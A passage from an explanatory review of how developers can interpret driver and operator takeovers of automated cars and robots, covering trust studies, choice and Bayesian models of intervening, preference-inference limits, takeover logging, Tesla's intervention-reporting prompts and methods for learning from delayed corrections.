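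Avetisyan and colleagues varied what people were told about automated cars separately from how the car drove. Before showing 70 people recordings of two automated rides, they gave some of them information stressing accidents, others information stressing safety benefits, and the rest no information. The information changed how much people trusted automated cars before the rides, but had no measurable effect on how risky they found the rides. The car's errors lowered trust and raised perceived risk and anxiety. On seven-point scales, average trust was about 5.2 after the ride without errors and 3.4 after the ride with errors, while perceived risk was 3.8 and 5.2, and anxiety was 3.0 and 4.4.

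These results suggest that people can start out suspicious and still judge a particular ride much as others do. They also show that an error can raise distrust, perceived risk and anxiety at once, which makes the motives hard to separate. Avetisyan and colleagues estimate that anxiety accounted for about 18% of the effect of errors on trust, but people rated their emotions and their trust at the same time, so the anxiety may not have come first. Nobody in the experiment could take over, so we don't know which of these feelings would have made them do so.

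### Whether people want the car to drive as they do

Several studies suggest that copying each driver's own style wouldn't prevent much of their discomfort, so the discomfort probably doesn't come mainly from unfamiliar driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, so many were wrong about how they drive. Haselberger and colleagues had 32 people ride along simulated country roads in four styles, one of which imitated the participant's own driving. Participants generally preferred a more passive style, and the researchers found no preference for the imitation.

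Ma and Zhang came to the opposite conclusion and recommend matching the car to the driver, within safe limits. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because defensive drivers would prefer the defensive car whether people want their own style or everyone wants a defensive car. The aggressive drivers' ratings could help separate these explanations, but the difference between their preference for the aggressive car (6.38 out of 8) and the defensive car (5.50) wasn't statistically significant. Neither car imitated an individual driver. Ma and Zhang also cite a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues, in which younger drivers were more comfortable with a replay of their own driving, while older drivers were more accepting of someone else's.

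Trust may explain part of the disagreement. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, a summary of work by Nojoumian and Craig, reports that people who trusted self-driving technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. Lee, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, tested 36 people with Level 2 automation and found that those with more trust preferred more aggressive styles. A driver who takes a bend at 60 km/h might want the car to take it at 50 until they trust it to steer properly at 60. Their apparent preference for gentle driving would then partly reflect distrust, and might fade as they came to trust the car.

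That explanation is plausible but unproven, because these studies compare people who trust automation with people who don't, rather than following the same people as their trust grows. Personality also seems to matter. In *MAVERIC* (2023), a study of personalised driving styles, more conscientious participants tended to want a car that drove more cautiously than they did. For now, a developer would do better to start with a style somewhat more cautious than the driver's own and let the driver adjust it, rather than copying their manual driving. It would also be sensible to check the driver's preference again after a few weeks, in case the early corrections came from doubts that have since gone.

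### Takeovers as a measure of trust

Researchers often treat takeovers as a sign of low trust, and on average this is partly right. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people with more trust took over less, and *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) also found that trust helped predict takeovers. But the relationship can be weak. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti gave 36 people a ride in virtual reality with buttons for intervening. Those with higher trust scores pressed the buttons slightly less, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant. A study this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

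Discomfort, distrust and perceived risk can all lead a driver to press the brake, so a developer couldn't interpret a single takeover even from a strong correlation across drivers. A driver can also distrust the car without touching the pedals, perhaps because taking over seems riskier than waiting. Feng therefore treats reported trust, willingness to delegate, actual use and understanding of the system's limits as separate measures.

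Lee and colleagues compared a car that adapted its driving style to the driver's trust with one that adapted to the driver's stated preferences, and the trust-based version led to fewer takeovers. A developer who interprets every takeover as a request for a different style may be overlooking the effect of trust on whether people step in.

### Observations that separate the motives

A developer could test for distrust by displaying what the car has detected on some approaches to parked vehicles and hiding it on others, while keeping the driving the same. If people brake less when the display shows the parked vehicle, some of their braking came from doubt that the car had detected it. If they brake just as often, the problem is more likely to be how the car approaches. The test separates distrust from discomfort better than it separates distrust from perceived risk, because a parked vehicle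 also seems less dangerous when people know the car has detected it.

This only works if the display is accurate and complete. Participants in the Japanese experiment complained that the display sometimes left out oncoming cars, which could have created the doubt it was supposed to remove. Showing a lorry that the car hadn't detected would be worse, because it would discourage drivers from braking when they need to.

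Repeating the same stretch of road can also help tell the three apart. Distrust should fade if the car keeps handling the road well, while a driver who dislikes sharp braking will probably still dislike it on the tenth approach. Perceived risk should vary with the traffic, so a driver who brakes only when there is oncoming traffic is probably reacting to the danger. But people who take over early, like the Tesla owner at the left turn, never see what the car would have done. A simulator or closed track lets them find out safely, although people may also get used to harsh braking after enough repetitions.

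The most direct method is to ask people about each correction right after they make it. In *Adaptive Driving Agent*, Goldman, Kraus and colleagues (2020) had 30 people ride in a simulated automated taxi and request changes on a tablet, such as "Less Speed" or "More Gap". After each request, the experimenter paused the simulation, asked what the person had meant and adjusted the car until it did what they wanted. Participants made 633 requests and rated how well the changes matched their intentions at 8.1 out of 10.

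Many participants asked for a lower speed when a jaywalker crossed in front of the car, because the car seemed to be approaching too fast, although it had enough time to stop. Their requests seem to reflect perceived risk more than a general wish to travel slowly. But each adjustment lasted until the end of the current pair of laps, so a request prompted by one pedestrian could also have slowed the car on an empty street. Braking earlier or more smoothly for pedestrians would have been a narrower response.

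"Why did you brake?" is probably too broad a question. As the Porsche commuters' voice notes showed, distrust can be hidden among personal preferences when drivers explain in their own words. It would be better to ask separately whether the driver thought the car had detected the lorry, how likely a collision seemed, and whether they would still have intervened if the car had braked earlier with the same gap. On a real road, the questions have to wait until the driver can answer safely.

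Feng points out that questions also affect later behaviour. A driver who is asked ten times in a morning whether the car detected something will start checking, and may take over more often as a result. The developer can limit this by asking after only a random sample of takeovers. The developer should also ask on some occasions when the driver did nothing, since this is the only way to find people who wanted to step in but held back.

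## Modelling the decision to take over

A developer can ask drivers about only some of their takeovers. For the rest, the developer has to infer the reason from the record, which requires a model of how people decide to step in. Most such models assume that people usually choose the option they expect to turn out better, but sometimes make mistakes.

### A noisy choice

As the car approaches the parked lorry, the driver's decision depends on how well they expect things to go if they take over (*A*), how well they expect things to go if the system carries on (*S*), and the cost of stepping in (*c*), which includes effort and interruption. The net advantage of taking over is

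*U = A − c − S*

A driver who weighed everything perfectly would take over whenever *U* was above zero. Real drivers misjudge and hesitate, so the models make the chance of a takeover rise smoothly with *U*. A common version is

P(takeover) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βU*))

Here *β* measures how closely people's choices follow their expectations. If *β* is zero, the driver is equally likely to pick either option, and if it is very large, the driver almost always picks the option they expect to be better.

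None of these quantities appears in a log. Suppose *β* is 1 and four drivers each assign a value of 10, on an arbitrary scale, to passing the lorry under their own control.

| Driver | *A* | *c* | *S* | *U* | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a wider gap | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| Likes the gap but doubts that the car has detected the lorry | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| Slightly dislikes the gap and already has a foot on the brake | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
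| Wants a wider gap but finds taking over awkward | 10 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 27% |

The driver with doubts would value the car's pass at 10 if it went as planned. But they see a 3% chance that the car will hit the lorry, an outcome they value at −90. The expected value of the pass is therefore 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−90) = 7. So a small doubt about a serious outcome has the same effect on *U* as a definite dislike of the gap.

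The first three drivers would produce identical logs, although only the first strongly wants more room. The fourth wants more room just as much as the first but usually lets the car carry on. A takeover is evidence about the sum *U*, but not about how much of it came from preference, effort or belief about the system. Recording a thousand takeovers on the same approach would only give a more precise estimate of that sum. To separate the parts, the developer has to change something that affects one without affecting the others, such as showing the driver what the car has detected.

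### Working backwards from a takeover

A developer can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about why a person took over. They start with a prior probability for each possible reason, multiply it by the probability of a takeover if that reason were true, and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 0.5 to this driver wanting a wider gap, 0.3 to the driver thinking the car hasn't detected the lorry, and 0.2 to something else. The developer also estimates how likely the driver would be to take over in each case. The driver then brakes.

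| Reason | Prior | Chance of takeover | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a wider gap | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Thinks the lorry is unseen | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The takeover has nearly ruled out "other" but has barely helped the developer separate the two main explanations. It slightly favours the unseen lorry, whose probability has risen from 60% to 80% of the wider gap's.

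At the next parked lorry, the display shows clearly that the car has detected it, and the driver brakes again. A driver who only feared that the car had not seen the lorry should now be much less likely to brake, so the developer lowers the probability of braking in that case from 0.8 to 0.2 and keeps it at 0.6 for the wider gap and 0.1 for "other". The display therefore makes this takeover far more informative than the first, and the posteriors become 0.78 for the wider gap, 0.21 for the unseen lorry and 0.01 for "other".

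All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on some of them. If the driver half distrusts the display, so that the chance of braking for fear of an unseen lorry falls only to 0.5, the probability of the wider gap is about 0.60 instead of 0.78. If there had been no display at the second lorry, the unseen lorry would be the more probable explanation, at 0.51 against 0.48 for the wider gap. Each further takeover without a display would make it more probable still, simply because the developer assumed that frightened drivers brake more often than drivers who want room.

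The calculation also assumes that the driver was watching, that only one of the listed reasons applies, that it is the same reason on both approaches, and that the two takeovers are independent once the reason is known. A driver startled by the first lorry may still be jumpy at the second, and the second takeover then adds less evidence than the calculation suggests. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) similarly points out that people often need several corrections to get a robot to do an intricate task right, and that a method treating each correction as a separate event misses how they are connected.

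### Options and what they stand for

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a developer can treat braking for a lorry, pushing a robot's arm and switching a machine off as the same kind of evidence. Each can be modelled as a choice that approximately maximises the reward the person has in mind. To do this, the developer has to specify the options the person was choosing from, which are often implicit, and a *grounding*, which is a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because the reward function scores what the robot does, such as the path it takes through a room, rather than human acts such as pressing a button.

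When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. Pressing the button stands for the robot's path up to that moment, followed by standing still. The press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the robot to stop there. If *r* is the reward function and *ψ(o)* is the behaviour that option *o* stands for, the chance of choosing *o* is

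P(*o*) = e^(*β·r(ψ(o))*) / (the sum of the same expression over all the options)

With two options, this is the same S-shaped curve as before, except that it has no separate penalty for stepping in and uses the robot's actual plan instead of what the person expected the robot to do.

That substitution can mislead the developer in the lorry example. If the driver brakes because they think the car hasn't detected the lorry, when the car was about to leave plenty of room, the developer will conclude that the driver would rather stop than pass with plenty of room. Jeon and colleagues take a different approach to a similar case, in which a person scolds a robot. The researchers compare what the robot did with what the person had expected, because studies show that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A model of takeovers also needs to include what the person expected the system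 to do.

The developer may also be wrong about which options the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this can lead to worse inferences. They also suggest treating the kind of feedback as a choice in itself, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or explain what was wrong. Similarly, a driver who brakes instead of lowering the set speed may be objecting to something more urgent than speed. But that inference doesn't hold if the driver had forgotten about the speed lever, because they didn't choose between the two.

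### Learning from a push

A physical correction also gives information about what the person wanted instead. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) consider a person pushing down a robot arm that is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table. A conventional controller gives way but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective.

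Their robot scores a path by adding up *features*, measurable properties such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop, each multiplied by a weight. The robot knows the features but not the weights the person would give them. When it feels a push, it bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person intended. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + *α* × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

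The number *α* sets how fast the robot learns. If the push lowers the total for height from 6 to 4 and *α* is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot then replans the rest of the task and keeps the mug lower without further pushing.

In a user study with three tasks, people spent less time and effort correcting an arm that learned in this way than one that returned to its original path. But Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objectives and showed participants the movement to aim for, because they couldn't know each person's private preferences. The study therefore shows that people can teach a robot an objective by pushing it, but it doesn't test whether the robot would have recovered an objective that participants chose themselves.

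The method also doesn't account for the decision to push. The model includes a penalty for the person's effort, but this drops out of the update because it doesn't depend on the weights. If nobody touches the robot, it learns nothing, whether the person is satisfied with its behaviour or finds correcting it too much effort.

Pushes also change things the person didn't mean to change. Someone pushing the arm towards the table may tilt the mug, and the robot may then learn that mugs should tilt. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this *unintended learning*. To reduce it, they let each correction update only the feature that the person most likely meant to change. In the lorry example, a driver who steers wide also moves closer to oncoming traffic, and the system would be wrong to infer that they prefer this. But if the driver wanted two changes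 at once, such as more room and a lower speed, the restricted system has to learn them from separate corrections.

### When the model leaves out what the person cares about

These calculations can only compare explanations the developer has supplied. Suppose the driver brakes because there are often children near the lorry, but the model contains only the gap and the speed. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the braking will be attributed to the gap or the speed. Including "other" among the reasons doesn't solve this if, as in the worked example, the developer gives it a takeover chance of only 0.1. Every takeover then counts as evidence against "other", even when the real reason is one the developer left out.

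Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way for a robot to detect this problem. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot to carry cups closer to the table, but distance to the table isn't among the robot's features. Most methods fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If the person's pushes look almost random under every available explanation, the estimate falls. A low *β* is a sign that the model may be missing something, and the robot can avoid learning much from the push.

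The warning isn't reliable. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot can often explain a push fairly well using the wrong features, and will then treat the effect of a missing feature as slight clumsiness by the person. This gets more likely as features are added, because a model with many features can explain almost anything. In the lorry example, the children's effect on the driver might go unnoticed for weeks if they are usually there when the gap is narrow. To notice it, the developer would need to see the driver brake for children beside a wide gap, or not brake at a narrow gap when there are no children.

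Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask a person for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the person teach the feature by guiding the robot from positions where it is strong to positions where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person might start with the arm right over the laptop and move it away. According to the paper, this needs less data than inferring the feature from complete demonstrations of the task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before it asks for demonstrations, so that the person knows what to show. A car can't ask its driver to guide it repeatedly past a child, but it could ask afterwards whether people near the road were a reason for the takeover.

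### Predicting when people step in

In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık model the decision to take over, including what the person expects the robot to do. They give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if they think the robot is equally likely to knock it over. People also have to decide before they see what the robot does, so they rely on a mental model of the robot.

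The method uses a *probit* rule, which turns an advantage into a probability using the cumulative curve of the normal distribution:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)

The expected value of the robot's action comes from the person's mental model. The rule is the same as the one at the start of the section, except that its S-shaped curve is slightly different. The developer chooses *c*, and a higher *c* means the person steps in only when the robot seems likely to do much worse than they would.

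In practice, nobody can give the robot a table of these values. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this problem by assuming that people choose better actions more often, and that the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The robot can then learn these probabilities without needing a reward function. One neural network learns the policy and another learns the person's mental model of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to better predict when the person stepped in, and also teaches the policy to reproduce what the person did next.

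When the person does not take over, training moves the policy towards the actions that the person presumably expected from the robot, so the method learns from these periods as well as from takeovers. In the lorry example, suppose the driver watches the car approach the first lorry and does nothing. The probability of doing nothing is 0.4 if the reason is the wider gap, 0.2 if it is the unseen lorry and 0.9 if it is "other". The probability of "other" therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.41, while the wider gap falls to 0.45 and the unseen lorry to 0.14. If the driver was looking at a phone, they were almost certain to do nothing whatever they wanted, so the developer should leave the probabilities unchanged.

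In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every method that Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with, after training on 15 attempts in each task. These simulations favoured MILE because the simulated people decided when to step in by following MILE's own rule. The tests with real people are more informative. A robot arm, already trained on 120 human demonstrations, had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance, and a person could take over with a games controller. With MILE, the arm reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of training with three attempts each, while the competing methods barely improved.

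Ten participants then supervised the same task. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, apparently counted by time step. MILE predicted these interventions better than a neural network without the choice rule, and better than always guessing that the person wouldn't intervene. This is decent evidence that the rule captures something about how people decide. But predicting takeovers well doesn't show that the model correctly separates the influence of the person's preferences from that of their expectations of the robot.

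MILE assumes that the person's mental model of the robot is accurate. The researchers helped to make this true by showing each participant three attempts by the robot beforehand. The assumption fails when a driver wrongly believes that the car hasn't detected a lorry, which is one of the cases a developer most needs to recognise. MILE's takeover rule also depends only on the current situation, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before stepping in.

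Silence is hard to interpret even when the person is paying attention. In the Japanese experiment with a stopped vehicle, participants had wanted to step in during about half of the manoeuvres they left alone. A high enough *c* could account for this, but then silence would be weak evidence that they were satisfied, and the developer would have to know *c* to tell how weak.

### Whether choices reveal preferences

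These methods all assume that people want what they choose, at least on average. The economist Amartya Sen challenged this assumption in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). People sometimes act from what he called commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even if another choice would leave them better off. A driver may be comfortable with the car's speed but brake because they believe a responsible person slows down beside a parked lorry. The driver chose to take over, but wouldn't find the ride more pleasant if the car slowed down by itself.

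Some economists reply that "preference" is only a compact description of what someone chooses, and makes no claim about their feelings or welfare. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). That definition would suit a developer who only wants to predict takeovers, but not one who wants people to be happier with the car, because takeovers could become rarer without the ride getting any better. Even so, Sen's driver has usefully revealed that they think cars should slow down beside parked lorries. A developer could reasonably respect that view, provided they don't mistake it for discomfort.

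People also make mistakes, and these are harder to deal with. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what they want, and a *planner*, which represents how they turn wants into actions, including their biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that connects the two.

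A driver who brakes for every parked lorry may be doing so to get more room. They may instead want nothing in particular and brake out of reflex. Or they may love passing close to lorries but be so bad at getting what they want that they always do the opposite. The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts the log as well as the other two. More data can't rule it out, even if the proof's assumption held and the observer knew exactly what the driver would do in every situation.

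Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Once the behaviour is known, an explanation in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way is very simple to describe. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so an explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite of what they really want is about as simple as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

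People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest addressing the problem by building a small number of them into the learning system. They also point to work in which a system starts by assuming that people are noisily rational, then adjusts its model of their planning to account for systematic errors.

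Some suitable assumptions about takeovers are fairly safe. Drivers don't want to hit lorries, and most will try to answer honestly when asked why they braked. The worked example relied on another assumption, that seeing the lorry on the display makes a driver less afraid that the car has missed it. This let the developer lower the takeover chance from 0.8 to 0.2, a change that no amount of driving data could have justified without some assumption of this kind. The proof is a reason to state such assumptions openly and test them where possible, such as by asking drivers whether they believed the display, but not a reason to take seriously the possibility that a driver secretly loves near misses.

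### The controls on offer

Whether people step in depends partly on what the controls allow them to do. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at Stanford University. Twenty adults rode in an automated car that weaved within its lane for ten seconds on four occasions. Half could intervene only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. The other half could also take control by holding the steering wheel, and the automation resumed as soon as they let go.

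Nine of the ten people with the gentler option intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who had only the button, although the car drove equally badly for both groups. In interviews, many drivers said they hadn't thought the driving was bad enough to turn off the automation. In the choice model, the gentler option reduced *c*, so a smaller objection was enough for people to act. A developer who compared logs from the two versions might have concluded that drivers with only the button cared less about weaving.

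With groups this small, the evidence is suggestive at best. Mok and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, but an exact test, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 0.14. The difference also did not appear in two other age groups. Seven of ten teenagers intervened with the gentler option and six of ten without it. Among people aged 60 and over, three of ten intervened in both cases. Participants had also heard that they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving, which probably discouraged everyone from intervening.

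The older drivers show that a lack of takeovers is not reliable evidence of approval. All of them said they had noticed the car driving poorly, but most did nothing. Many still trusted it, and many found the simulator's steering difficult. On a five-point scale, they rated their own driving at 2.80 on average and the car's at 3.65. They may have left the car alone because they didn't expect to do better, which corresponds to a low *A* in the choice model.

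An attempt to intervene can also go unrecorded if the person uses a control that has no effect. Four of the five adults who intervened when only the button worked tried the steering wheel first, although the researchers had told them to use the button. A log of only button presses would have placed these takeovers too late and missed anyone who tried the wheel and gave up. Developers should therefore also record inputs that have no effect.

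Too little time can restrict people's choices as much as a missing control. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers in a simulator responded to an automated car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. They scored the decisions using gains and losses that 315 people had rated in a survey. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their decisions came close to the best available. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious decisions, such as always avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested. The drivers were responding to suggestions, so the 3.5-second threshold may not apply to unprompted takeovers. But if hurried drivers consistently lean towards caution, lowering *β* won't correct for that bias, because a lower *β* only makes the modelled choices more random.

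### When a takeover is faithful evidence

A takeover is good evidence of how a person wants the system to behave when the following conditions hold:

- The person was watching and meant to step in.
- They were free to let the system carry on. If the design, the law or a passenger required them to act, the takeover says little about what they would have liked.
- They had a roughly accurate idea of what the system was about to do, including what it had detected.
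- They had time to decide, and knew of a control that did what they wanted without much effort.
- The developer's model includes whatever they were reacting to.

A developer can check some of these conditions more easily than others. The log may show whether the system was within its operational design domain and how long the driver had to react, and a camera can show whether the driver was looking at the road. The developer will find it much harder to establish what the driver expected the car to do, and needs to ask the driver or vary what the driver sees, as in the example with the display. The last condition is the hardest because the developer may not know what is missing. Repeated takeovers that fit the model poorly are a reason to look.

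Even a faithful takeover shows which way the person wants the system to change, but not how far. Suppose a driver wants the car to leave a gap of 1.5 metres when passing, and each metre less lowers the value of the pass to them by 5 points. If taking over carries a penalty of 1 point for them, they will take over half the time at a gap of 1.3 metres. If the penalty is 3 points, they won't take over that often until the gap shrinks to 0.9 metres. A developer who widens the gap only until takeovers become rare may therefore leave it well short of what the driver wants, especially if the car is awkward to take over.

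## Recording a takeover and finding the behaviour it objected to

To apply any of these models, a developer needs to know what the system was about to do, what the person did instead, and when. The path the car took isn't enough, because once the driver has control, the path no longer shows what the system would have done.

Gao and colleagues recommend dividing each episode into the time before the takeover, the takeover itself and the time after the system resumes. The record should separate the actions the system proposed from those that it or the person carried out. It should also include what triggered the takeover and how the episode ended.

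| What to record | In the lorry example | What the developer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's proposed action, before and during the takeover | The path the car planned round the lorry | Tell what the driver rejected |
| The vehicle's actual movement | The path the car followed | Tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out |
| The person's action | Steering and brake pressure | Learn what the driver did instead |
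| Times of takeover and handback | When the driver braked and when the car resumed | Separate the driver's driving from the car's |
| Outcome | Whether the car got past the lorry safely | Tell whether the takeover helped |
| Software version | The release running that day | Tell whether an update has already fixed the fault |
| Reason, if the driver gives one | A voice note | Tell a dislike of the gap from a fear that the car hadn't seen the lorry |

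Differences between the planned and the actual movement can cause many takeovers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ChairNav*, describe a self-driving electric wheelchair that didn't follow its plans exactly, so it drifted about 18 cm sideways in three seconds on straight stretches. They attributed 34% of takeovers to errors of this kind. After they added a correction for the drift, the share fell to 10%. A developer who had recorded only the chair's movements might have wrongly concluded that the user disliked its plans.

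Even the times of takeover and handback need some interpretation. In Huang and colleagues' work, the wheelchair's joystick springs back to the centre, so one long correction can appear in the log as several short ones. They therefore count takeovers less than two seconds apart as one.

A good outcome after a takeover shouldn't count in favour of what the system did before it. If the driver grabs the wheel and gets the car past the lorry, a training method given only the safe pass may rate the car's approach to the lorry as good. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot-learning method, TORL-VLA, that prevents this. When it estimates how good the robot's earlier actions were, it ignores any success that came after a person stepped in.

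The developer also needs to know what the person was trying to do. Gao and colleagues distinguish a *protective withdrawal*, in which someone pulls the robot out of trouble, from a demonstration of how to recover and carry on with the task. An operator may jerk a robot's arm back to stop it dropping a cup, then reposition the cup and finish washing it. A robot that copied the jerk would learn to back away from cups. Similarly, a driver who brakes to a halt behind the lorry has shown that they found the car's approach unacceptable, but not how to pass a lorry. If they then steer round it at a steady speed, they have given a demonstration the car can copy. One takeover can contain both, so the developer should label its parts separately.

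### Asking drivers why they took over

For part of 2026, Tesla required drivers to explain why they had taken over from its Full Self-Driving system. The system had previously shown a prompt to record a voice note, which disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, an update kept the prompt on the screen until the driver recorded a note or chose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical".

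Drivers quickly found that the options didn't always fit. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driking* (2026) gives the example of its writer, who sometimes backs into a parking space to charge the car, a manoeuvre the system didn't offer. The writer usually chose "Preference", which wrongly indicated to Tesla that something about the driving had been unsatisfactory.

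Some drivers avoided the question by pressing the microphone button twice, which sent an almost empty voice note, until Tesla made each note last at least three seconds, as Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reported in June. By then, the menu options were "Navigation", "Parking", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla had dropped "Preference" and "Discomfort", the two most informative about whether people liked the driving. No version of the menu had an option for drivers who doubted that the car had seen something.

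In November, Tesla removed the menu. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were so annoyed by it that they chose "Critical" every time, but that Tesla's reason for removing it is unclear. These press accounts don't show what share of the answers were careless. If the share was large, the "Critical" label would have been nearly useless for finding dangerous driving. A button marked "no complaint" would probably have produced fewer but more honest answers.

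The answers may still have been useful taken together. Infobae reports that Elon Musk named parking problems as the top reason for takeovers and announced that the car would learn where its owner likes to park. That seems sensible, even though some of those drivers, like the Teslarati writer, wanted a different manoeuvre and had no objection to how the car drove.

### Why the fault comes before the takeover

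A log records the exact time of a takeover, but the behaviour the person objected to usually happened earlier. People need time to notice a problem and react to it, and the controls take a moment to respond. People also wait, sometimes for several seconds, to see whether the system will correct itself.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that leaves its path and heads towards a tree. If a person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In their study, people supervising simulated cars often took over late without meaning to. Some didn't react in time, while others saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see if it would recover. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to wait longer as the system improves and they trust it more, so a delay measured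 in the first month may underestimate the delay in the sixth.

To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on three equal-sized sets of corrections from a program acting as the expert. The robot scored 4,165 on average with the least delayed corrections and 3,343 with the most delayed. Its attempts also ended early about three times as often with the most delayed set. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) also found that adding a fixed delay worsened the performance of RLIF, an existing method that learns from when people intervene, although the paper's own method still performed well with the delay.

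A takeover may also not be a response to any single bad action. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined records of real people supervising a robot and compared each action the robot proposed with the best one available. The proposed actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. In the steps before a takeover, though, the robot had stopped making progress or started to regress.

The start of the takeover is also a problem. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, studied a humanoid robot whose operator takes over with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment. The operator has to match the robot's posture before taking control, and even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time getting used to the robot's position. A policy trained to copy everything they did performed worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and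 it often hesitated too.

*ROVE* therefore divides the takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and places a large penalty at the boundary. The penalty lowers the scores of everything that led up to it, including both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster. The method has several other parts, so these figures don't show how much the placement of the penalty contributed. Drivers whose hands are already on the wheel should adapt faster than someone controlling a humanoid, but they also overcorrect.

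### Early work on late feedback

Researchers were already dealing with late feedback in the 2000s. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program learn a task such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and chooses actions it predicts the person will approve of.

Because people take a moment to react, TAMER can spread each signal over several recent actions, weighting each action by how likely it is that the trainer was reacting to it. Suppose a trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If the trainer signals disapproval at 10.0 seconds, TAMER divides that signal among the actions taken between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. An action that lasted from 9.2 to 9.5 seconds gets half of the signal.

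This works well when the delay is mostly reaction time, which doesn't vary much. It is harder to apply when a driver waits to see whether the car will move out, because the wait depends on the driver's patience and trust in the car. But after taking over, the driver also shows what they would rather have done, which is information TAMER's signals lacked. Two recent methods use this demonstration in opposite ways.

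### Carrying a takeover forward

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) observe that a system that has just made a mistake is likely to keep making it for the next few moments, so they apply each correction to situations the system hasn't reached yet.

In the driving simulator, the program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. The person sees this path as a row of dots and takes over if it looks wrong. At each step while the person is driving, the method records what the person did and what the car would have done. It then copies this comparison to the next *L* positions the car would have reached.

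Each copy is a *preference pair*, meaning two actions for the same situation, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. If *L* is 4, each step of human control produces five pairs, one for the car's real position and four for predicted ones. Training makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones, and also teaches the policy to imitate the person's actions in the real positions.

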